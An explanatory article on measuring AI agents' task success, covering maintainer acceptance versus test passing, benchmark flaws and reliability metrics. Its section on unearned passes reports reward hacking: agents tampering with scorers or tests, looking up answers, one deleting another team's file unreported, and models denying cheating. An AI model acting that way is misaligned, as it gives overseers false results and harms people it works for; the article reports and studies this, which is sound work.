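# Task success rate in AI agent products: acceptable output, parallel work and the cost of checking

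## What it means to hand a task to an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal over many steps, using tools such as a file system, a web browser or a command line. A person who delegates a task gives the agent a goal, gets a finished result back, and then has to decide whether it is good enough to use. Task success rate is the share of delegated tasks whose result meets a stated standard. Companies that sell agents track this rate closely, partly because they expect a higher rate to let one person run dozens or even hundreds of agents at once.

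*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, gives the example of a developer with three tickets, which are written requests for work on a piece of software: add a feature to the part users see, fix a bug in the part that runs behind it, and write some tests. The developer opens a separate session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for each ticket. The session working on the bug stops to ask for clarification, and the developer answers while the other two continue. When the session working on the feature finishes, the developer reviews the result and asks for a dark theme as well. Each session eventually returns a set of changes, which the developer has to accept, send back or discard.

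In software, the decision to accept a result leaves a record. A team keeps its code in a shared codebase, and anyone who wants to change it submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and comment on. Merging the pull request adds the change to the codebase. Before merging, the team usually runs automated tests, small programs that run the code and check whether it does what it should. Acceptance is separate from passing these tests. It means a responsible person has decided that the change can be merged or, outside software, that a memo can go to the client.

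In its *Research Update* (2025), METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, judged a pull request mergeable as it stood only if the core function was right, the tests and documentation were adequate, the formatting was clean, and the code had no other flaw likely to block it, such as being hard to read or maintain. The results looked better when scored by automated tests alone.

In *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, also counts a session that produced pull requests as productive only if someone merged at least one of them. The company rejected lines of code as a measure because a mechanical rewrite can change thousands of lines in an afternoon, while a two-line fix can take hours of investigation. Many useful sessions produce no pull request, such as those spent scanning for security holes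 or finding the cause of a bug. For sessions without a pull request, Cognition built a classifier to filter out the useless ones. It discards, for example, sessions in which the agent asked a question and the user never replied.

Checking means finding out whether a result is acceptable, by reading it, testing it or having another model review it. Supervision is all the human work around an agent, including briefing it, monitoring it, answering its questions, and checking and repairing its results. The developer in the example supervised the agent by answering the question about the bug, but had no result to check yet.

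### From lines of code to whole tasks

In 2021, OpenAI gave the name Codex to a model that completed lines of code as a programmer typed and that powered GitHub Copilot. In May 2025, it reused the name for what *Introducing Codex* (2025) describes as a software engineering agent that runs in the cloud and can work on "many tasks in parallel".

Chat products came in between. Cat Wu is head of product for Claude Code and for Cowork, Anthropic's agent for other kinds of office work. In an April 2026 interview, transcribed in StationLM's *How Anthropic’s product team moves faster than anyone else* (2026), Wu described the products of 2024 as chat-based and Claude Code's generation as action-based. An agent carries out the steps that a chat product would only describe to its user.

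At first, people who handed over a whole task still watched the agent closely. Claude Code came out in February 2025, and Wu told Simon Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, about reading every permission prompt (the agent's request to take some action) very carefully in those days and often refusing. Tasks were also short. In March 2026, the team behind the cloud agents of Cursor, a company whose early business was autocompletion, said in Latent Space's *Cursor's Third Era* that users had been giving agents jobs of thirty seconds to three minutes and reading the changed lines afterwards. Users were moving to jobs of up to three hours that come back with a video of the new feature working. daily.dev's *The third era of AI software development*, a summary of a post by Cursor's chief executive, reports that users of the company's agents outnumbered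 users of its autocompletion two to one, and that agents on remote machines created 35% of its internal pull requests.

Running several tasks at once caught on quickly in several places. Devin 2.0 let teams run several Devins in parallel in April 2025, according to the research firm Sacra, a month before OpenAI launched its agent. Wu says running several Claudes became popular at the end of that year. These developments came so close together that crediting any one company with the idea would be guesswork.

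The number of agents one person runs has since grown sharply. In January 2026 VentureBeat's *The creator of Claude Code just revealed his workflow* described how Boris Cherny kept five agents in terminal tabs numbered 1 to 5, with a notification whenever one needed input. By June Cherny was telling a conference audience that he had run "a few hundred" agents that morning and ran tens of thousands on some days, as Fortune (2026) reported. He explained that a Claude Code session now has subagents, which are further Claudes working under it, so the number of agents can far exceed the number of tasks a person has handed out. In September 2026 Anthropic began testing Projects, in which a user assigns a batch of tasks and asks for one combined status update. According to a speaker profile of Wu on the site of the conference organiser AI Engineer, each thread works on its own copy of the code, and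 someone or something still has to reconcile overlapping changes.

### What the Codex team learned about delegating

In *OpenAI Codex Team*, a Sequoia Capital podcast interview from soon after Codex launched in 2025, the researcher Hanson Wang and the product lead Alexander Embiricos of OpenAI discussed what delegating a task requires of the user. Codex had its own computing environment in the cloud. The user described a task, and Codex returned a pull request, sometimes half an hour later. Embiricos contrasted this with pairing, where a programmer and a model go back and forth in the same editor and the programmer can do only one thing at a time.

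OpenAI's models could already beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests, Wang said, but they were not that good at producing code a team would merge. So the team trained its o3 model further on the taste of professional engineers: how to describe a change, match the style of the surrounding code, test the work and show that the tests had run. Embiricos likened this training to a gifted graduate's first three years on the job.

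Many people who tried Codex before launch did not find it very useful. The team looked at how colleagues inside OpenAI worked with similar tools and saw that they differed in having what Embiricos called an "abundance mindset". They would try anything, sometimes several times, and see what worked. OpenAI changed its introduction for new users to push them toward running many tasks in parallel. Someone who had run 20 tasks in a day, or in an hour, had basically understood the tool. The heaviest users inside OpenAI were producing ten or more pull requests a day.

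At one in the morning before the launch, the team was stuck on a broken animation. An engineer pasted a description of the bug into Codex and ran four attempts at a fix in parallel. Three failed, one fixed the bug, and the animation shipped. The engineer ran four attempts because the problem was hard and any one of them might fail. The failures were presumably easy to spot, since anyone can see whether an animation plays. Wu expects parallel work to grow for nearly the opposite reason, because people will come to trust each attempt.

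Asked what happens to the person who has to review all this code, Wang said that Codex cites its own work, including the commands it ran and their output. He expected much of the time engineers spend writing code to shift to reviewing it. He thought people would keep reviewing for the foreseeable future, because whether a change is correct may depend on something nobody put in the task description. In the product's first version, the developer who had asked for the code decided whether it was worth showing to the team, and the team then reviewed it before it entered the codebase. Embiricos said he did not exactly know how review would work once agents wrote most of the code. Wang also guessed that fully specifying an hour-long task before handing it over might take 10 to 20 minutes, and suggested asking the agent for a plan first.

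### Task success as the thing to build

Wu describes the individual task as the "core building block" of both Claude Code and Cowork, and the question is whether the agent can "consistently produce acceptable output that you're able to either merge or share". The rest of Wu's plan follows from this. As models improve and the success rate rises, people who used to run one task at a time run about six, and later perhaps 50 or even hundreds. The work then has to move off the user's own computer, which doesn't have enough memory for it. The product has to show people which tasks need attention, agents have to verify their own work well enough that a user can quickly confirm a task is finished, and a correction to one run has to carry over to all later ones.

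Three months later Wu gave Willison a somewhat different standard. When the team tests changes to Claude Code's built-in instructions, it mainly looks at whether the agent, given a complete definition of the task and the full codebase, makes the right decisions, fully fixes the bugs and passes all the tests. An engineer can score that in a lab, but whether a result is fit to merge or share depends on what a colleague or customer will accept. A success rate therefore means little unless its author says which standard it uses.

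Cognition has also changed how it measures Devin's success. Its *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) introduced Devin as able to resolve 13.86% of real software issues from start to finish, according to automated tests. This was far above the previous best for an unassisted system. Eighteen months after launch, *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* led with hundreds of thousands of merged pull requests. Unlike the earlier figure, this total reflects whether customers accepted the work, but it is not a success rate because it leaves out the work they rejected.

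### The argument in five premises

These plans rest on an argument about how much one person can get done, and Wu states nearly all of it. Only the premise about rising success depends solely on how good the models are. The others also depend on how people use their attention and what they do with the results.

1. A result is worth something only if a person can merge it or share it after a tolerable amount of checking. If a feature comes back nearly finished, somebody still has to find out what is missing and supply it. And if a result takes as long to verify as it would have taken to produce by hand, nobody has saved any time. There are exceptions at the edges: Cognition concedes that a session can do useful work even when the team closes all its pull requests unmerged, and leaves such sessions out to keep its estimates conservative.

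2. Success per task is rising. Wu's example is the to-do list in Claude Code. Early on, a user might ask for a change in 20 places in the code, and the agent would change five and stop. An engineer added a to-do list, and the product kept reminding the agent to finish it. From Claude Opus 4 onward the models worked through such lists unprompted. Willison (2026), in *Highlights from my conversation about agentic engineering on Lenny’s Podcast*, sees a turning point in November 2025, when coding models went from mostly working under close watch to doing what he asked almost every time. By July 2026 Wu was saying that Anthropic's Fable model could build many features from a single prompt.

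3. As success rises, each task needs less human attention. Someone who expects an agent to go wrong watches every step, as Wu did in February 2025. Someone who has seen it succeed many times over can leave it alone until it finishes and then check the result quickly. The relief may come late and all at once, though. Wu sees little value in an automation that works 95% of the time and urges people to put in the effort to reach 100%, because only then can they rely on it.

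4. So one person can run more tasks at once. An agent that works alone for half an hour leaves its user with half an hour to fill, and the developers whom Long and colleagues interviewed started extra sessions for just that reason, with three at a time the most common number. If each task takes less attention, the same working day has room for more of them. The number of agents that one person can keep usefully busy at the same time is called fan-out. An agent that sits waiting for an answer does not count toward it.

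5. So that person's useful output rises in step. If a developer goes from two tasks at a time to ten, and the tasks are of the same size and succeed as often, about five times as much accepted work should come out. One of Cursor's engineers compared the coming gain to a wider pipe, as opposed to faster water. In Lenny's Podcast's *Head of Claude Code*, from February 2026, Cherny had five agents running during the interview, spoke of 10 to 30 pull requests a day, and put the rise in productivity per engineer at 200%. As for whether anyone needs that much more software, Embiricos expects demand to grow as software gets easier to write, with more of it made for a single team or even a single person.

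## Finished, passing and acceptable: three measures of success

People who report that agents are succeeding more often may be counting different things. The loosest standard is that the agent reports the task as finished. A stricter one is that automated tests pass, and the strictest is that a responsible person accepts the result. Collecting an agent's report takes no extra work, running tests takes a little computer time, and deciding whether to accept the result takes part of a skilled person's day. This is presumably why so many published success rates are based on tests.

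*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task on which work can be finished and passing but not acceptable. A C++ program prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write one function, LOG_WARNING, that prints a warning with the right prefix to the standard error stream, the channel programs use for warnings and errors, and then use that function wherever the program issues a warning. Some warnings run over several lines, and the project's maintainer, who looks after the code and decides what goes in, wants every line to go through the new function. Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, consistently sent the first line through LOG_WARNING and wrote the rest straight to the error stream.

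Both versions print the same text on the screen, so a test that checks the program's output will pass both. But if someone later changes LOG_WARNING to send warnings to a file, the first line of each long message will go to the file and the rest will stay on the screen. The maintainer considers this enough reason to refuse the change.

An agent's own report is weak evidence even when the fault is much more obvious. When the early Claude Code stopped after updating five places out of 20, a user who assumed it had finished would have been wrong. Asking the agent doesn't always help either. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, looked for cheating by five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

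### What maintainers made of code that passed

In March 2026 METR measured the gap between passing and acceptable output, starting from SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used coding benchmarks. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a model gets a codebase and a description of a real problem reported in it, then changes the code. It passes if the project's tests succeed on the result. The benchmark has 500 such problems from 12 open-source projects.

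METR took solutions produced by five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. It turned them into pull requests on private copies of the projects and paid four active maintainers to review them. Two of the maintainers worked on scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, one on Sphinx, which generates documentation, and one on pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests, covering 95 of the benchmark's problems. They either accepted each change or asked for revisions and gave the main reason. METR did not reveal which changes came from a model, but the maintainers may sometimes have guessed, because AI-written code has recognisable habits and the human changes were already part of the projects' history.

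Reviewers also disagree with one another, so METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its solutions accepted scores 50%.

On this adjusted scale, the models' pass rate on the automated tests averaged 24.2 percentage points higher than their acceptance rate, compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. Even allowing for their inconsistency, the maintainers would not have merged about half of the solutions that passed the tests.

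The 68% matters as much as the gap. The maintainers sent back nearly a third of these changes, although all of them had already gone into the projects and the maintainers judged them on average to be about 90% of the way to mergeable. Much of the disagreement must therefore be about final details, and agents should not be expected to reach an acceptance rate near 100% when people don't. The 68% is also based on only 47 changes, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower, and METR did not account for this uncertainty in its results.

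Fussiness over details doesn't explain the whole gap. METR repeated the analysis with a lower threshold, counting a solution as good if the maintainer judged it more than 80% of the way to mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that threshold, but the models' scores were still roughly half their test scores.

Maintainers rejected solutions for three main reasons. Some solutions did not fix the problem or had bugs of their own, some broke other code in the project, and some worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found that more of its passing solutions did not work properly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

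The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Since Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, it is unclear how much of the difference comes from the project and how much from the reviewer. A team that wants to know its own acceptance rate will have to measure it with its own reviewers.

METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults, and it does not present the gap as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually gets comments and tries again. The maintainers could not run the usual automated checks, but METR told them the solutions had passed tests and asked them to overlook missing tests in the pull request, which favoured the agents. The changes were also small, with the human versions averaging about 17 lines. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet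 4.5, dates from September 2025, more than a year and several generations ago.

Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but METR calls this only suggestive. When it included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a far larger margin of error. The study gives good reason to adjust a 2025 test score downward, but almost no evidence on whether that adjustment should grow or shrink with newer models.

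### The benchmark wears out

OpenAI abandoned the benchmark used in METR's study before the study appeared. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) gave two reasons.

One was that the tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each. It found serious faults in the tests or the problem description in 59.4% of them. One problem asked for a change to a program that draws diagrams of code, so that it would take account of Python's type hints. The tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the description. A solution that met the description but used another name would fail before the tests checked anything else.

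The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The problems come from public codebases, which AI companies use as training data. Given only the ID number of one task, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task and of the human fix. Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a four-line fix, including the exact wording of a comment. All the leading models OpenAI tested could reproduce some material of this kind. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training.

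The faulty tests matter for METR's study because METR assumed that maintainers would also have rejected any solution that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 problems and found only one where the tests had rejected a valid solution. OpenAI's audit suggests a bigger problem, since it found faulty tests in 59.4% of 138 problems, which is 82 problems or about 16% of the whole benchmark. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI deliberately picked problems that a model often failed, while METR's 27 were a small and haphazard set. But if the tests rejected good solutions, the true gap between test scores and acceptance was somewhat smaller than 24 points. This would not change the finding that maintainers turned down many of the solutions that passed.

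OpenAI recommended that other companies use SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but later withdrew that recommendation too. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken. Most of the problems again came from tests that required details the tasks didn't state. For 9.4% of the tasks, however, human reviewers' most common complaint was that the tests checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. Some tasks can therefore make the pass rate too low and others can make it too high, and nobody can tell the net error from the rate alone.

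### Grading for the merge

Cognition tried to build a benchmark, FrontierCode, around the maintainer's decision whether to merge. For the first version, from June 2026, Lu and colleagues had more than 20 open-source developers write tasks based on projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each task. The maintainer lists the requirements for a solution and marks as blockers those it must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of all the requirements it meets, including those on style and readability that would not stop a merge.

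Ordinary tests cover part of this. The benchmark also runs the agent's own tests on the old, broken code, where they should fail, because a test that passes on broken code can't detect the bug. Other checks cover whether the agent changed files it should have left alone. A language model adapts the benchmark's tests to the names the agent has chosen, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem. A language model also judges qualities such as readability, so the results for part of the maintainer's standard depend on how a model interprets it.

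Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks, 43% more blockers and more weight on thoroughness. For example, a prompt may point out a bug in one part of the code when a neighbouring part has the same bug, and a thorough agent should find and fix both. The prompts are deliberately informal. Cognition contrasts them with a task from Terminal-Bench 4.0, another coding benchmark. That task's prompt lists what the agent need not build and states exactly how much faster than the original the result must run, which is more detail than people usually give when they delegate tasks at work.

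Every model scored lower on the stricter version. Claude Opus 5.5 fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5%, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 fell from 44.2% to 17.7%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the best result in its comparison.

That 49.1% is an average of rubric scores in which every blocked solution counts as zero, not the share of changes a maintainer would merge. Since a solution that clears all the blockers can earn at most 100%, the share that clears them must be at least 49.1% and is probably higher. The tasks are also harder than the average ticket, because Cognition picked them to separate strong models from weaker ones. The standard is severe even for human work. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, partly because reviewers kept finding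 cases that the merged version had overlooked. METR's maintainers also sent back nearly a third of merged human work.

### Passes that the agent has not earned

An agent can also pass a test without doing the job the test is meant to check. Researchers call this reward hacking. For example, an agent told to make a failing test pass could edit the test.

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan began publishing how often AI agents cheat. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. One agent, asked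 to free up space in a shared storage area, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. The run would have passed a test that checked only for free space.

Cheating rates differ widely between models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates depend on how many openings for cheating Gray Swan built into its scenarios, so they can't simply be subtracted from a success rate measured elsewhere. But they do mean that two products with the same pass rate may need very different amounts of checking from their users.

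*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating inflated the pass rate of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity challenges, auditing every run. Under the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the time. In more than a third of those passes the agent had cheated, for example by finding a published solution on the internet or reading the answer from a file in the testing system. Without the cheated passes, the rate was 26.1%. Listing what was forbidden and warning the models that cheating meant automatic failure greatly reduced cheating but did not end it, and four models cheated more under such warnings. These challenges are unusually easy to cheat on because each has a short secret answer that a model can look up or steal. A request for a new feature has tests but no such answer.

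### Scoring sessions from real use

Benchmarks use prepared tasks. Companies that sell agents can also study how customers and staff use them for their own work, though the companies seldom learn what became of the result. Anthropic has published two success rates from real use of Claude Code, which appear to conflict because it defined success differently for each.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports on agent sessions run by the company's own staff. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such task, a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the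 machines and little else. In about two hours, Claude traced the crashes to an obscure debugging setting and confirmed a fix, which would normally take two to three days.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers a much wider group of people, with about 400,000 sessions by some 235,000 users between October 2025 and April 2026. Here too, a model reads each transcript and judges whether the person succeeded, partly succeeded or failed. Another pass through the transcript checks for hard evidence of success, such as passing tests, a commit (a saved change to the code) or pull request that matches the work, or the user saying outright that it worked. "Verified success" means that the model judged the session a full success and found at least one piece of this evidence.

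Anthropic also had the model rate how well each user knew the subject of the task. An accountant who has never programmed but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert on that script. Users rated intermediate or higher reached verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions, and at least partial success in 91% to 92%. For novices, the figures were 15% and 77%. Anthropic left out sessions with no clear goal, about 8% of the total.

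So the same sessions yield a success rate of about 30% or above 90%. The higher figure includes every session in which the user got only part of what they wanted, while the lower one leaves out sessions that went well but left no evidence of success. Many users probably commit their work after the session ends, or close the window when they have what they need. People also often use Claude Code to plan a change or understand an existing program, which gives the agent nothing to commit or test, but that can't be the main reason the lower figure is so low. Among sessions that did change code, verified success was still only 34% for people in software occupations and 29% for everyone else.

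A session is also more likely to count as a verified success if the user confirms the result. In sessions that changed code, managers had the highest verified success rate of any large occupation, slightly ahead of software engineers. Anthropic suggests that managers may be good at directing an agent, or may simply be more likely to confirm that they got what they asked for.

The staff figure of 76% isn't directly comparable with the other figures. It covers one kind of task, at one company, with users who know the tool unusually well. Partial successes don't count towards it, and neither do sessions that needed correcting, even if they ended well. A session can count as a success without hard evidence.

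All these figures depend on a model reading transcripts, which leave out much of what matters. Anthropic acknowledges that it can't see whether anyone used the code or threw it away. If a user finds a fault the next morning and repairs it by hand, or a novice never notices it, the transcript still shows a successful session. If an expert catches the same fault and complains, the transcript looks worse, so the measured advantage of experts could be too small. Where success means an absence of corrections, the rate can also rise because people check less closely. Users who trust an agent more check it less, so trust could in principle explain part of a rise like the one from 26% to 76%. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because in Anthropic's example of the crashing jobs the fix either worked or didn't.

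The evidence for verified success also doesn't prove that the output was acceptable. A passing test and a commit show that the code ran and that somebody, possibly the agent, saved it. The half-converted warnings in the C++ program would have counted as verified success. Anthropic treats whether code works and whether another engineer can understand and build on it as separate questions. It cites the session data for the first and relies on staff opinion for the second. Staff are divided, though many think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

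### How a better agent can have a lower success rate

A single success rate is hard to compare over time, even if every output is judged correctly. People give an agent harder work as they come to trust it, and harder work fails more often.

In a hypothetical team, 20% of the tasks given to an agent are hard, and the agent completes 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones. Out of 100 tasks, it completes 72 of the 80 easy ones and 10 of the 20 hard ones, for an overall success rate of 82%. A new model then raises success to 95% on easy tasks and 70% on hard ones. Impressed, the team starts to delegate work it used to do itself, until 70% of the agent's tasks are hard. The agent now completes 28.5 of every 30 easy tasks and 49 of every 70 hard ones, so its overall success rate falls to 77.5%.

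| | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Share of hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, old work | 90% | 50% | 20% | 82% |
| New model, old work | 95% | 70% | 20% | 90% |
| New model, new work | 95% | 70% | 70% | 77.5% |

The agent got better at everything, but its success rate fell by 4.5 points. The better model alone would have raised the rate by eight points, and the harder work lowered it by 12.5. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, which can also make a product look better than it is. If a company signs up many new customers with simple requests, the agent's success rate will rise even if the agent hasn't improved.

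The work people give to Claude Code has changed. Anthropic found that between October 2025 and April 2026, the share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while writing and data analysis together grew from about 10% to 20%. Its estimate of what the average task would cost on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%, though a more expensive task isn't necessarily harder for an agent. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the success rate in its staff figures in the short term.

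The usual remedy is to report success separately for each level of difficulty, as Anthropic does for its staff with four levels from trivial to open-ended. Another remedy is to apply the new success rates to the old mix of work, as in the middle row of the table. Both assume that each level stays equally difficult over time, which may not be true. The open-ended problems that engineers hand over in May could be harder than those they handed over in November. If so, the true improvement is larger than the figures show.

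The corrected rate is the right measure of whether the agent has improved, but the uncorrected rate shows how often the person running it has to deal with a failure. At a 77.5% success rate, that is more than one task in five, and the failures are now mostly in hard tasks, where they are likely to take longer to find and repair. If people keep using better models to attempt harder work, success rates can rise at every level of difficulty without reducing the amount anyone has to check.

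### Work that people share instead of merging

A memo or a market analysis isn't merged like code and usually has no tests, so anyone who wants a success rate for office work must first define an acceptable deliverable. OpenAI's GDPval, a benchmark from September 2025, uses a professional's work as the standard. According to OpenAI, experts in 44 occupations wrote the tasks from their own experience and kept them private to reduce the risk that models would train on them. Trained reviewers compare the model's deliverable with a professional's, without knowing which is which, and judge whether the model's is better, as good or worse as a whole. The main figure is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties. Claude Opus 4.1 led at launch with just under half, and by December 2025 OpenAI reported about 71% for GPT-5.2.

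The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released in October 2025, comes closer to measuring whether anyone would pay for the result. Its 240 projects are real freelance jobs, in fields such as architecture, video and game development, that a person has already completed. Evaluators compare the agent's work with the human's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as the finished commission. The best agent at launch met that standard in 2.5% of projects.

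The scores of just under half and one in forty came within about a month of each other, and the gap between them is wider than any gap between models at the time. Much of the difference comes from the work itself. A GDPval task is a defined piece of work based on supplied materials, while a freelance project can take a person days and end in a folder of files that all have to open and fit together. The standards also differ. A tie with a professional shows only that the two deliverables are about equally good, and a client might have sent both back. These scores all date from 2025, before any of the models in the FrontierCode 2.0 comparison existed, so they don't show how often an agent's office work is acceptable now.

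## Consistency when the same task is repeated

Suppose two agents each succeed on 80% of the tasks a company gives them. One, the erratic agent, has an 80% chance of success on every task. The other, the steady agent, always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest. Real agents fall between the two.

The company can't tell the two agents apart by giving them ten different tasks picked at random. It should expect about eight good results from either agent, and luck affects both counts equally. The agents differ when the same task is repeated. If someone picks a task at random and runs it five times, the erratic agent gets all five right only 33% of the time (0.8⁵), while the steady agent does so 80% of the time.

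| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| A single run succeeds | 80% | 80% |
| At least one of five runs succeeds | 99.97% | 80% |
| All five runs succeed | 33% | 80% |

The steady agent is usually easier to delegate to because its users can learn which kinds of task it handles well. They can check each kind once, do the ones it fails themselves, and mostly stop checking the rest. They can't predict the erratic agent's next run from an earlier success, so they have to keep checking everything. The steady agent's advantage depends on users being able to recognise which tasks are alike. If the tasks it fails have nothing visible in common, users can't predict whether it will succeed at a new one.

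The erratic agent is better when failures are easy to spot and another attempt takes little time or money. Two attempts give it a 96% chance of at least one success, while a second attempt doesn't improve the steady agent's chances. The Codex team benefited in this way from making four attempts to fix a broken animation.

### Pass@k and pass^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, the chance that a single run succeeds. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers calculate each measure for every task in a benchmark, then average across the tasks.

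Pass@k is older than pass^k, and *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues. τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark in which agents handle customer-service requests, introduced pass^k, according to *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026).

The obvious way to measure pass@3 is to run each task three times and see whether anything worked, but this gives a noisy estimate. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models, recommends running each task more often and counting the successes. Say there are n runs, of which c succeed, and write C(n,k) for the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Then:

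- pass@k = 1 − C(n−c,k) / C(n,k)
- pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

The fraction in the first formula is the share of possible sets of k runs that contain only failures. The second formula gives the share that contain only successes.

If an agent succeeds in eight of ten runs and k = 3, any three runs must include a success because only two failed, so pass@3 is 1. There are 120 ways to choose three runs out of ten and 56 ways to choose three of the eight successes, so pass^3 is 56/120, or 0.467. Cubing the success rate instead gives 0.512, which is too high on average because it treats the measured 80% as the agent's exact chance of success.

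A cruder shortcut is to raise the average for the whole benchmark to the power k. This errs in the other direction, giving 33% for the steady agent instead of the true 80%. At least one published figure may have been calculated this way. Arachne Mag's *AI's Reliability Gap* lists the best score on TaxBench, a benchmark of tax work, as about 78% for pass@1 and 29% for pass^5, and 0.78 to the fifth power is 0.289. A true pass^5 that low would mean the model was about equally likely to succeed on every tax question, easy or hard, which is implausible.

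Other results fall between the two extremes. *LOGIGEN* (2026) reports that a model handling retail requests on a successor to τ-bench succeeded in 81.6% of single runs and got all four runs right on 56.1% of tasks. An erratic agent with the same average, equally likely to succeed on every run, would have got all four right on 44% of tasks. A steady agent, which gets the same result every time it repeats a task, would have done so on 81.6%. On a banking version of the benchmark, Arachne Mag reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in about 37% of single runs and got all four right on 21% of tasks, far above the 2% expected of an erratic agent.

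Pass@k can hide large differences between models. Wan and colleagues ran 19 models five times each on tasks that involve calling other software over the web. The best and worst models were seven points apart when one success in five was enough, and 44 points apart when all five runs had to succeed. *SWE Atlas* (2026) found that coding agents' pass^3 scores were a third to a half of their pass@3 scores.

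### When repeats matter

Someone who gives an agent ten different tickets mainly needs the average success rate, because it predicts how many the agent will get wrong. None of the tickets repeat, so pass^k matters little for this work.

If an agent prepares the same report every working day and each run has a 95% chance of success, a month of 20 reports has only a 36% chance of passing without a failure. Cat Wu's view that an automation which works 95% of the time has little value makes sense for recurring work like this. The figures in the report change and somebody may reword the request, so a good record on identical runs isn't quite enough to show that the agent is reliable.

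An agent's good record can also go out of date. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, the operator has to retest whatever the change affects. A team that has learned by experience which tasks its agent handles may have to learn this again after the next model release.

### The Princeton reliability study

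*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), from Princeton University, is the broadest attempt to measure agent reliability. Its four dimensions of reliability, with twelve metrics in total, are based on how engineers define reliability in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries.

Consistency is whether the agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Outcome consistency measures whether repeated runs agree in success or failure. If the agent succeeds on a share p of its runs of a task, the score for that task is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if every run ends the same way and 0 if half succeed and half fail. Three other metrics compare the kinds of action the agent takes, the order it takes them in, and what the runs cost.

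**Robustness** is whether the agent still succeeds when conditions change. The researchers made tools fail, changed the format of data, and reworded instructions to include the kinds of typos and abbreviations real users write. Each score is the agent's success rate under the change divided by its normal rate, capped at 1.

**Predictability** is whether the agent's stated confidence is a guide to its results.

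**Safety** covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as refunding the wrong amount, and how much harm results. The researchers leave safety out of the overall score because a rare disaster could have little effect on an average.

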